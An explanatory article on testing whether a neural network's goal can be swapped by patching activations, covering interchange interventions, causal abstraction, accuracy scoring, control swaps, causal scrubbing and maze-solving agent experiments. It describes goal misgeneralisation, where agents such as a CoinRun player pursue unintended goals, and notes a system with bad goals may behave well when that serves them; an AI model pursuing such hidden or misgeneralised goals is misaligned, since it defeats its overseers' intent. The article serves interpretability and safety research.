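# Swapping a neural network's goal by patching its activations, and how to read the result

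## What a goal swap is and why researchers try it

A goal swap is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network once while it pursues one goal and once while it pursues another, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's behaviour follows the copied goal. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks, and researchers have used it on maze solvers, puzzle solvers, language models and robots. Most of the interest comes from AI safety, because a network can behave well throughout training and still have learned a goal that nobody intended. Being able to find that goal inside the network and change it would help a great deal.

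### Networks, activations and agents

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. A complete calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. A network that works on images often arranges its activations in channels, each of which is a grid of numbers whose positions correspond to positions in the image.

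Whoever runs the network can see every part of this calculation. A researcher can stop a forward pass partway, read any activation, overwrite it and let the remaining layers run. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this removes a standard obstacle to working out cause and effect, since scientists usually cannot observe everything that matters. The hard part is finding a simple description of what so many numbers do.

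A network becomes an agent when its output is an action that changes its next input. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions, for example going left with probability 0.9 when it sees a particular view of a maze. Many agents are trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. The sequence of situations and actions over many steps is called a trajectory. Trajectories are better evidence of an agent's goal than single steps, because one step to the left fits almost any goal, while forty steps that go around two walls and end at a piece of cheese fit far fewer.

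### How the swap works

Researchers swap a network's goal with an interchange intervention, which uses two runs of the same network, a base run and a source run. The researcher picks a site, meaning a layer together with a token position, a channel or a time step, and replaces the base run's activations there with those from the source run. The rest of the base run is then computed from the replaced activations. In symbols, the intervention recomputes N(b) with V set to V(s), where N(b) is the network's output on the base input b and V(s) is the activations at the site V on the source input s. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it this way, as a function of a network, a base, a source and a site.

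The same operation is also called activation patching, causal tracing or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) calls the base run the recipient and the source run the donor.

Geiger and colleagues explain the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first adds x and y, stores that sum at some site, and then adds z. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Copying the site's value from the source run into the base run should then give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the site held only x, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the finished total, the answer would be 15. An answer of 12 is good evidence that the site holds x + y because neither run produces 12 alone, since the base run gives 6 and the source run gives 15.

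An agent is in a room with a ball and a box, and it gets a one-word cue that names one of them. In the base run, the ball is on the left, the box is on the right and the cue is "ball", so the agent walks left. In the source run, the box is straight ahead and the cue is "box", so the agent walks forward. The swap takes three forward passes, as in the walkthrough for non-experts in *PatchLens* (2026). One pass runs the source input and saves the activations at the site. Another runs the base input and records the normal behaviour. The last runs the base input again with the saved activations written in.

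If the patched agent still walks left, patching that site made no difference to this choice. If it walks forward, the patch probably carried over a movement or a place from the source run, since this room has no box ahead. If it walks right, it is heading for the box's position in the base room. This is called retargeting, because the agent pursues the source run's goal in the base run's situation. As with the 12 in the sum, neither run produces this result alone. If the agent moves erratically, the patch has probably broken something. A single step to the right is weak evidence of retargeting, so a careful experimenter lets the agent keep walking until it reaches an object.

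Researchers copy activations from a second run, although setting the site to zero would be simpler, because zeroing removes everything the activations carried. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which part of the model processes the landmark, and patching in activations from the original sentence in Italian shows which part processes the language. The swap tests only what differs between the two inputs, so it is precise, but the choice of inputs matters a lot.

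### Why anyone wants to change a network's goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the team moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Formally, the agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its trajectories must be more likely under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. An agent that fell into pits would instead show a capability failure, which the team considers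 less dangerous because incompetence limits what an agent can do.

The same team trained an agent that went to the corner of a maze where the cheese used to be, and another that hoarded keys in a game that rewarded only opening chests. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. But this remedy requires researchers to already suspect which two things went together in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a broader remedy, training for the worst case on levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable. This made agents more robust to goal misgeneralisation, though the training methods did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

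Rewarding a goal does not guarantee that the agent adopts it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described one way this can happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective, which the system represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights, and the network it produces might be one too, for instance if it plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the objective in its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever worked in training, and no programmer specifies it. For example, if all the doors in the training mazes are red, an agent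 that tries to reach doors and an agent that tries to reach red things earn the same reward, and they look alike until the doors are blue.

If a network represents its objective separately from the rest of its computation, it might be possible to replace that objective. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), a post better known by the second half of its title, "Just Retarget The Search". The plan is to find the network's internal concept of whatever its developers want it to pursue, find its internal search process, and point the search at the concept. This assumes that the network has formed a suitable concept, such as what the user intends, and that training has given it a search process that works for many goals.

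In a follow-up post that spells out the assumption about search, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. His example is route-finding software, where the same program can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento when given different endpoints. He expects training to favour this design partly because search can use itself to solve subproblems. One way to plan the trip to Seattle is to plan the trip to Sacramento first, and a planner with a changeable destination can do both.

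The proposal needs a network that represents its goal in one place and has planning machinery that works for any goal, so that overwriting the goal redirects everything downstream. Plenty of competent networks might not work this way, because their goal is implicit in a large number of habits. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader objected that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, so training will push hard toward rules of thumb, which may well suit only one goal. Another gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win would be no use for maximising the number of pawns. Wentworth replied that good shortcuts depend mostly on the environment. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. Argument alone seems unlikely to settle this, and the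 answer may well differ between networks.

Wentworth acknowledges that his plan doesn't help developers choose the right goal. He also doubts that it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

A goal swap is a less ambitious version of his plan. The researcher reuses a goal that the network has already formed in another run, rather than writing a new one into it. This avoids having to work out how the network encodes goals. It also means that a successful swap is not, by itself, evidence that anyone could install a goal the network never had.

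### Three claims that a successful swap might support

Say the patched agent walks to the box. One might draw any of these conclusions, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The site affects behaviour.
2. The site carries the goal that the network uses.
3. The network has a general search process that reads its goal from the site.

If the agent changes course after the patch, it follows almost automatically that the patched site affects behaviour. The same would be true if the activation encoded "turn around" rather than a goal.

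If the site carries the goal, later layers must combine that goal with information about whichever room the agent is in. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that flexibly combining goals with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Experimenters test for this in rats by moving the water in a maze to a new place. A rat seems to have a goal rather than a habit if it soon stops running to the old place. The equivalent test for a patched agent is to rearrange the furniture. The agent should reach the box from the left, from the right and around a chair.

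Even an agent that passes all of this may not be searching. It could have a separate bundle of reflexes for each object, plus a switch that selects a bundle, and the site could be the switch. Swapping "ball" for "box" would then work in every room. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes what may be such an agent. It has about 5 million weights and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The author retrained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at earning the new reward. This experiment swapped weights rather than activations, but it raises the same question of interpretation. The author thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals,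 which are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. The transplants showed no sign of a common slot that would accept an arbitrary goal.

### Why watching the agent or decoding its goal is not enough

Researchers are mainly interested in a goal swap as a way to learn whether the site carries the goal. Two easier methods seem to show this without any intervention.

One is to watch the agent, but several goals usually fit what it does, as with the red doors. Even after Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin, the agent's run to the right was consistent with a preference for a tall, left-facing wall, and they needed further experiments to favour "move right". Behaviour also reflects everything else an agent needs besides a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026)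 gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text and told it to walk to a goal square. A wrong move could mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal or that it had a poor picture of the grid. They decoded that picture from the activations and found that, on average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on the decoded grid. They add that a system with bad goals may behave well whenever good behaviour serves those goals. Watching the agent also can't show which site, if any, holds the goal.

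The other method is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something, such as the position of the goal, from the activations at a site, without changing the network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports probes that predicted the agent's next achievement or next item with high accuracy. Probes given only the raw game observation were also highly accurate, because the situation often makes the next move obvious. Pushing the activations along the directions that the probes had learned did not make the agent pursue other goals. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

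Arghal and colleagues tried both reading and patching on the same model. Their probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, though it tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal too. They then patched in activations from runs in which the goal or the agent stood somewhere else, choosing pairs of grids that called for different moves. But patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers and four groups of token positions, including the positions where the probe had worked. The move also stayed the same in all 144 control swaps, where it was supposed to.

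The model doesn't ignore the goal, since it usually walks there. Arghal and colleagues think that information about the goal is spread across layers, so changing it in one layer leaves enough of it intact in the others. Patching every layer at once did change the move when they patched either the tokens that spell out the grid or the token just before the answer. But replacing the activations for the grid tokens at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, which would of course change the move.

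## Stating the hypothesis and choosing inputs that isolate the goal

A changed move is weak evidence about goals by itself. A goal swap is a proper test when the experimenter first writes down what the patched agent should do, then picks inputs on which it would do something else if another explanation were true. Geiger and colleagues describe a three-stage procedure for this: write the hypothesis as a causal model, match the model's variables to places in the network, and run interchange interventions to check the match. If the match holds, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, so the approach is called causal abstraction.

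### The goal as a variable in a small causal model

A causal model here is a list of variables with a rule for working out each one from the others. The agent in the room needs four variables. Two are inputs: the cue, and the layout L, which records where the objects and walls are. The other two follow from these rules:

- G, the goal, is the object that the cue names.
- A, the action, is the first move on the shortest route to G in layout L.

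The rules' main assumptions are that the cue affects the action only through G and that the layout does not affect G. Either assumption could be false of a real network. An agent might compute where to walk directly from the cue and the layout, without ever representing "blue" separately from a location.

Next, the experimenter decides which activations correspond to the variable G. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition of such an alignment. It sorts the network's activations into groups that do not overlap, with one group for each variable in the causal model and one for the activations that correspond to no variable. It also translates the activations in each variable's group into values of that variable. The activations at a site on a given input count as whatever value the variable takes on that input, so nobody has to work out the translation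 by hand. For example, the activations that arise when the cue is "blue" count as "blue". If two inputs with different goals produce identical activations at the site, the same activations would have to count as two different values, and the hypothesis that this site carries the goal fails.

The experimenter then makes matching interventions on the causal model and on the network. In the causal model, G takes the source run's value and the base layout stays as it is. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe this half as freezing the environment, changing the variable and letting the causal model generate the behaviour that results. In the network, the site V takes the activations it had in the source run. Write C for the causal model, N for the network, b for the base input and s for the source input.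 The hypothesis is that, for every b and s,

N(b; V ← V(s)) = C(b; G ← G(s)).

The left side is what the patched network does, and the right side is what an agent with the source run's goal should do in the base run's room.

This equation concerns only one variable, and testing the whole causal model would mean swapping the others as well. That is feasible for a toy task, such as the one Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through, where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. They built the network by hand to follow the causal model, and a program confirmed that every swap matched. Nobody can check every swap for a robot that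 sees through a camera. A goal swap tests one variable on a sample of pairs, so even a perfect score doesn't show how the agent handles the layout.

The possible values of G also need some thought. *Causal Abstraction* borrows the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because scarlet would have worked just as well. Similarly, an agent that walks to a red ball may be seeking red things, or balls. Swapping "red ball" for "blue box" changes both colour and shape, so the result won't show which goal the agent has. Adding a red box and a blue ball to the room would make it possible to distinguish these goals.

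### Scoring the match

Few trained networks satisfy the equation for every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs on which it holds. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ N(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ)) = C(bᵢ; G ← G(sᵢ)) ]

The sum runs over n pairs of base and source inputs, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the comparison usually covers only the most likely token.

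*Causal Abstraction* states the formula as an average over a probability distribution of interventions. The experimenter has to choose that distribution, and a poor choice can inflate the score. If the base and source are always the same input, each swap replaces activations with identical ones, and IIA becomes the network's ordinary accuracy at the task. A competent network would then score close to 100% at every site, including sites that do nothing. Pairs of different inputs can inflate the score in the same way if the causal model predicts that the swap won't change the behaviour.

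Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrated on "impactful" pairs, for which changing the variable changes the causal model's output. Their experiment used BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took 1,000 examples that the unpatched network got right, tried all one million ordered pairs at each candidate site, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked in both directions. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every site the team examined, but swaps showed that the network used it at only a few of those sites.

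### Goal, location and next action

An agent setting off towards a blue object on its left has a goal identity (the blue object), a target location (the left) and a next action (moving left). These three variables are usually correlated, and a network may well compute them at different stages between the cue and the move. The experimenter wants to know which of them a particular site carries.

The information in a model's activations can change within a single run. Arghal and colleagues probed their grid-walking language model before and after it reasoned about its move. The activations held broad information about the grid and multi-step plans before the reasoning, and were more focused on the next action afterwards. Copying activations from a late token position could therefore change the agent's next action without transferring a goal.

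The smallest useful example is a room with a red object on one side and a blue object on the other. The base cue is "red" and the source cue is "blue". An experimenter patches some site and checks whether the agent now walks to the blue object in the base room.

Suppose first that the layout never changes, with red always on the left and blue always on the right. The source agent walks right. If the site carries the goal, the patched agent looks for blue in the base room and walks right. If it carries the target's location, the copied location is "right", and the agent walks right. If it carries the next action, the agent repeats the source agent's move and walks right, so the patch scores 100% in all three cases.

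In this design, even copying the network's finished answer would pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying a language model's entire last internal state before the output has exactly the same effect on the output as replacing the entire input. In the language tasks they study, the predicted output is the source input's own next token. Similarly, when goals are swapped in a fixed layout, the predicted move is the one the source agent made anyway.

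Suppose the experimenter decides which object goes on the left by tossing one coin for the base room and another for the source room, which gives four equally likely combinations. In an open room the location and the next action still coincide, so they share a column.

| Base room | Source room | Site carries the goal | Site carries location or action | Site does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red left, blue right | red left, blue right | right | right | left |
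| red left, blue right | blue left, red right | right | left | left |
| blue left, red right | blue left, red right | left | left | right |
| blue left, red right | red left, blue right | left | right | right |

A site that carries the goal scores 100%, because the goal hypothesis predicts every move in its column. A site that carries the location scores 50%, because it sends the agent to the side where blue was in the source room, which is correct only in the half of the pairs where the two layouts match. An inert site scores 0%, because the agent still walks to red, which is never on the same side as blue.

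The scores change if the experimenter tests the location hypothesis, which predicts the moves in the next column. A site that carries the location scores 100%. An inert site scores 50%, because the agent still walks to red, and whenever the two layouts differ, red in the base room is on the same side as blue was in the source room, so the swap counts as a success. A site that carries the goal also scores 50%, from the pairs with matching layouts. A score of 50% on the goal hypothesis shows that the swap affected the agent's moves, but on the location hypothesis an inert site can produce the same score.

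A score of 50% on the goal hypothesis is hard to interpret. The site might carry the location, or the patch might have disrupted the agent so much that it picks a side at random. Reporting the score separately for matching and differing layouts helps distinguish these explanations. Patching a site that carries the location gives 100% on matching layouts and 0% on differing ones, while an agent that picks at random scores about 50% on both.

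In this room, restricting the test to impactful pairs doesn't separate the location hypothesis from the goal hypothesis. It removes the pairs with differing layouts, where the location hypothesis predicts no change, and so lowers the inert site's score to 0%. But in all the remaining pairs, the goal and the location predict the same move, so a site that carries the goal scores 100% on the location hypothesis. Because there are only two sides to walk to, no single pair can give three explanations three different outcomes.

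Adding a third place solves this, as in the earlier example with the ball and the box. If red is on the left and blue is on the right in the base room, and blue is straight ahead in the source room, each explanation predicts a different move. Choosing the places is more efficient than randomising over all three, because randomising would put blue in the same place in both rooms a third of the time. A site that carries the location would then score 33% on the goal hypothesis by chance. Choosing only pairs in which blue's place differs between the rooms reduces that to 0%.

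The location and the next action still coincide, because in an open room the way to an object straight ahead is to go straight ahead. Some walls in the source room separate them. Put the source agent in an alcove, with walls in front of it and on both sides, so that it has to step back before it can go round to the blue object. The base room stays open. The patched agent's first move can now be any of four:

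- Left, towards red, if the patch does nothing.
- Right, towards blue in the base room, if the site carries the goal.
- Ahead, to where blue was in the source room, if the site carries the location.
- Back, if the site carries the source run's next action.

### Choosing pairs for a real experiment

The same reasoning applies in environments more complex than this room, where several moves are often correct for a single goal. The two goals' sets of correct moves in the base room should not overlap. On an open grid, an agent can start towards an object up and to the right by going either up or right. If the other object is up and to the left, going up is correct for both goals, so patching a site that has no effect on the agent's move can still count as a success. Ideally, the moves that the location and action hypotheses predict should also fall outside the source goal's set.

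The agent also has to be competent in both unpatched runs. Otherwise there may be no goal to copy, or no goal-directed behaviour to redirect. Competence depends a lot on the environment. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. On one set of grids with two equally short routes, it reached the goal only about three times in four. In such a setting, many swaps would fail because the agent got lost.

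A third unpatched run is worth adding, with the source run's cue given in the ordinary way in the base room. This is the situation the patch is supposed to imitate. If the agent can't find the blue object when asked for it, a failed swap in that room provides no evidence about where the goal is. Filtering out such pairs limits the result to rooms where the agent does well, and the experimenter should report how many it removed.

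An agent that is good at its task may still be drawn to objects it doesn't need. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. If an agent were similarly drawn to blue objects, a patch that merely weakened its current goal would send it to blue, and the experimenter would wrongly record a successful swap from red to blue.

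Swapping in both directions reveals whether a patch sends the agent to blue whatever the source run's goal was. Such a patch scores 100% on swaps from red to blue and 0% on swaps from blue to red, and these separate figures are more informative than their 50% average. Tanyel and Ayvaz build their test sets so that every pair also appears with base and source exchanged. Exchanging the runs would cause a problem with the alcove, because every route out of it starts with a step back, so the first move would not show which goal the agent was pursuing. It is better to keep the open room as the base and exchange the colours of the objects and cues.

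The hardest problem is probably correlated features. A patch copies everything at the site, including any other feature that differs between the two runs along with the goal. If the red object is always a ball, if blue is usually on the right, or if the text always lists the target first, a successful swap could be due to shape, side or word order. Correlated features also cause goal misgeneralisation, as with the coin in CoinRun, but here the experimenter can build new inputs that separate them. Training the patch doesn't avoid the problem, because if the features vary together in all the training pairs, the patch can succeed by copying any of them.

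Counterbalancing breaks such correlations by making each feature equally common with each goal. This can take little work for layouts. Arghal and colleagues reflected their grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the length of the best route, and none made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. An experimenter can apply the same changes to a few good pairs to get a set in which blue appears in every direction equally often.

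The inputs also need to separate the goal from the wording of the cue. If the cue is always "go to the red object" or "go to the blue object", a site that carries the goal is hard to distinguish from one that carries the colour word. The instruction "go to the object that is not blue" contains the word "blue" but, in a room with one red and one blue object, sets red as the goal. With this as the source cue, patching a site that carries the goal should send the agent to the red object, while patching a site that carries only the colour word may send it to the blue one. This test requires that the unpatched agent can follow the instruction correctly.

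### Control swaps

Swaps that should leave behaviour unchanged are as useful as those that should change it. The simplest control uses the same goal in another layout. Both cues are "red", but red is on the left in the base room and on the right in the source room. If the site carries the goal, the swap replaces "red" with "red", and the agent still walks left. If the site carries the location or the next action, the agent walks right. This control also shows how much damage patching does by itself, since a damaged agent may start wandering even though its goal has not changed.

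Another control changes the goal but not the correct move. Suppose red and blue are both on the left in the base room, one behind the other. In the source room, the cue is "blue" and blue is on the right. The goal hypothesis predicts that the first move will still be left, while the location and action hypotheses predict that it will be right. If the agent keeps walking, this control becomes an ordinary goal swap, because the agent should finish at blue instead of red.

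The reverse arrangement, in which the two runs have different goals but make the same move, is a control for the action hypothesis. The two-object room pairs with differing layouts are an example. Red is on the left in the base room and blue is on the left in the source room, so both agents walk left. Copying only the action "walk left" therefore changes nothing, whereas copying the goal makes the base agent turn round and walk right, towards blue.

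If patching a site has no effect on the agent's behaviour, the site passes every control in which the agent should carry on as before. Controls therefore count in favour of a site only if goal swaps at the same site redirect the agent. In the grid-walking language model, goal swaps at single layers left the move unchanged, as the control swaps did, so the control swaps are evidence only that patching did no damage.

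### Causal scrubbing

The same-goal control relies on the general principle that if a hypothesis correctly identifies the variable a site carries, activations there should be interchangeable between any two inputs with the same value of that variable. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned this principle into a test of a whole hypothesis. The hypothesis has to specify which parts of the network matter, what each computes and how they connect. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

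The procedure starts at the output and works backwards through each part of the network that feeds into the current one. If the hypothesis gives that part a meaning, the procedure randomly picks another input on which the meaning has the same value, then repeats the process on that part with the new input. If the hypothesis treats the part as unimportant, the procedure takes that part's activations from a completely random input. A single forward pass may end up combining activations from dozens of inputs, and one of Redwood's tests used up to 51.

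In the two-object room, the hypothesis might be that one site carries the goal, another carries the layout, and nothing else affects where the agent walks. In a test run where the agent should walk to red on the left, the goal site gets activations from another run with the goal "red", the layout site gets them from another run with the same layout, and everything else gets them from a run with a random goal and layout. If the hypothesis is right, the agent always walks left. If the supposed goal site carries the target's location instead, the agent walks left only half the time, because red was on the left in only half of the runs with the goal "red".

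Scrubbing also catches a hypothesis that puts the goal at the wrong site, which the same-goal control can miss. If the supposed goal site is inert and the goal is actually at a site assumed to be unimportant, the same-goal control doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the inert site passes. Scrubbing replaces the goal at the actual site with the goal from a random run, so the agent walks to red only half the time, which is no better than chance.

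Redwood tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The team scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the performance of the untouched network and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. A claim about which components pass on the important information recovered 88% when combined with one more detailed claim, and 84% when combined with another. Combining all three claims lowered the score to 72%, since a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and has more chances to be wrong. On a small language model, the team's first account of how the model continues repeated text recovered 35% of the performance, and they used the method to revise that account until it recovered 86%.

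Few researchers have built on the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later commented under Redwood Research's post that it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thinks they look bad because they are unimpressive. A hypothesis about a network's goal is easier to test with this method than a full account of the network, but it must still include some claim about where the network represents the layout.

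Causal scrubbing cannot replace goal swaps. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, it uses the causal model only to find inputs that share a value and never intervenes on that model. It can show that the hypothesis accounts for what the agent already does, but it doesn't predict where the agent will go when the goal is changed from "red" to "blue". It also requires exactly equal values, which works for two colours but is awkward for a goal such as a position in a large maze. Few runs there share the same target, so researchers have to decide how close two targets must be to count as equal.

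The method also cannot make up for badly chosen inputs. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset. If blue is always on the right and red always on the left, two runs share a goal exactly when they share a target location. The hypothesis that the site encodes the goal and the hypothesis that it encodes the target location then permit the same replacements and get the same score.

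## Two worked experiments in maze-solving networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside an agent that collects cheese in mazes. To their knowledge, they were the first to locate one in a trained policy network. A later study extended the work to an agent with several targets. Both studies redirected an agent by changing its activations. Most of the changes were edits the researchers designed by hand, which is a different experiment from copying activations between runs.

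### An agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

The cheese agent is one of 15 maze solvers that Langosco and colleagues trained while studying goal misgeneralisation. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns at every position in an image. It has no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the run.

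When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes, heads for the top-right corner in others and occasionally does neither. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each destination. Mini and colleagues focused on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. In 5,239 of these mazes with cheese outside the training block, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

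The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square or to the corner. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square seemed to affect the agent's choice even after the team accounted for walking distance, although a good planner should consider only walking distance. A statistical model that used three such distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy.

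This agent fails to go to real cheese in more than a quarter of such mazes, so even a patch that perfectly imitated moving the cheese would fail about as often.

### Swapping the channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They looked through all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that tracked the cheese.

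In the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position. A channel can track the cheese without affecting the agent's moves, so they swapped the channels between mazes. Their procedure borrows from causal scrubbing and is a true interchange intervention. For each position the agent could be in, it copies the eleven channels from a random source maze into the base maze. The source maze has its cheese either at the same coordinates as the base maze or somewhere else.

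When the source maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent often moved as if the cheese were there. The agent's behaviour looked almost unchanged when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps from a different cheese location changed the most likely action at a decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for swaps from the same location.

### What the 40% and the 11% measure

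The 40% includes every change in the agent's most likely action, whatever the new action was, so it is not the share of swaps that worked. Suppose the base agent is about to turn left for the cheese, and the corner is to the right. The swap removes the signal at the real cheese's position and adds one elsewhere. The agent may then turn right only because it no longer detects the cheese on the left and heads for the corner by default. That turn would be included in the 40%, even though the agent is not pursuing the source run's target.

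The 40% figure can also undercount successes. If the real cheese and the copied position are both down the left branch, an agent that has switched targets still turns left, so the swap appears to have had no effect.

To calculate a retargeting rate, the team would have needed a prediction for each maze. The best prediction is probably the move that the unpatched agent makes when real cheese is at the copied position, because this accounts for positions where the agent would ignore even real cheese. Mini and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison by eye. The patched agent went to the copied position when that position was near the top-right corner and ignored it when it was far away, much as the agent treats real cheese.

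The 11% for control swaps would be zero if the hypothesis were exactly right, because the copied activations would be identical to the ones they replaced. The channels must therefore carry something besides the cheese's position, perhaps information about the walls, which also differed between the mazes. Some of the 11% may come from decisions so finely balanced that a tiny disturbance can change the most likely action. Both kinds of swap bring in activations from a maze with different walls, so the difference of 29 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of the cheese's position than the 40% alone.

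The team also repeated the swaps with eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117. For this comparison they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Source cheese in the same place | Source cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the hypothesis predicts, moving the source cheese increased the disturbance only for the channels that track it. But swapping those channels disturbed the agent more than swapping random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, thought these results were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. One possible reason is that the team picked unusually influential channels. An average over all squares also hides large changes at a few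 important ones, such as the decision square.

### Setting one activation by hand

In their most striking result, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a square of their choice, without using a second run. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

In an interchange, the new values come from a real run, so the network produces them on some input. The team chose +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze and keeping one that worked well. The edit shows that a strong enough signal at a position can attract the agent, but it doesn't show that signals of this strength normally guide it. Turner and colleagues originally called such edits "patches". A month later they changed the word to "modification" because many of the edits did not copy activations from another forward pass.

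The edit also leaves the signal from the real cheese in place, in channel 55 and in the other ten channels, so the later layers receive signals for cheese at two positions. When the team also overwrote the rest of channel 55, they could steer the agent about equally well, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

A hand-made edit, unlike a swap, tests whether the researchers understand how the network encodes positions well enough to write an encoding themselves. In this respect it is closer than a swap to Wentworth's plan of pointing a network at a target the developer chooses.

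To measure the effect over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and calculated what they call the normalised path probability. For a direct path of t steps, this is

P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the agent, at square sᵢ, takes the action aᵢ that continues along the path. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone. It was 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

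These figures are geometric means, so they describe a typical step, not the chance of reaching the square. If every step of a ten-step path had probability 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a wrong move or a pause about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). At 0.695 per step, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. Its chance of reaching the square could be higher, because it could also get there after a detour.

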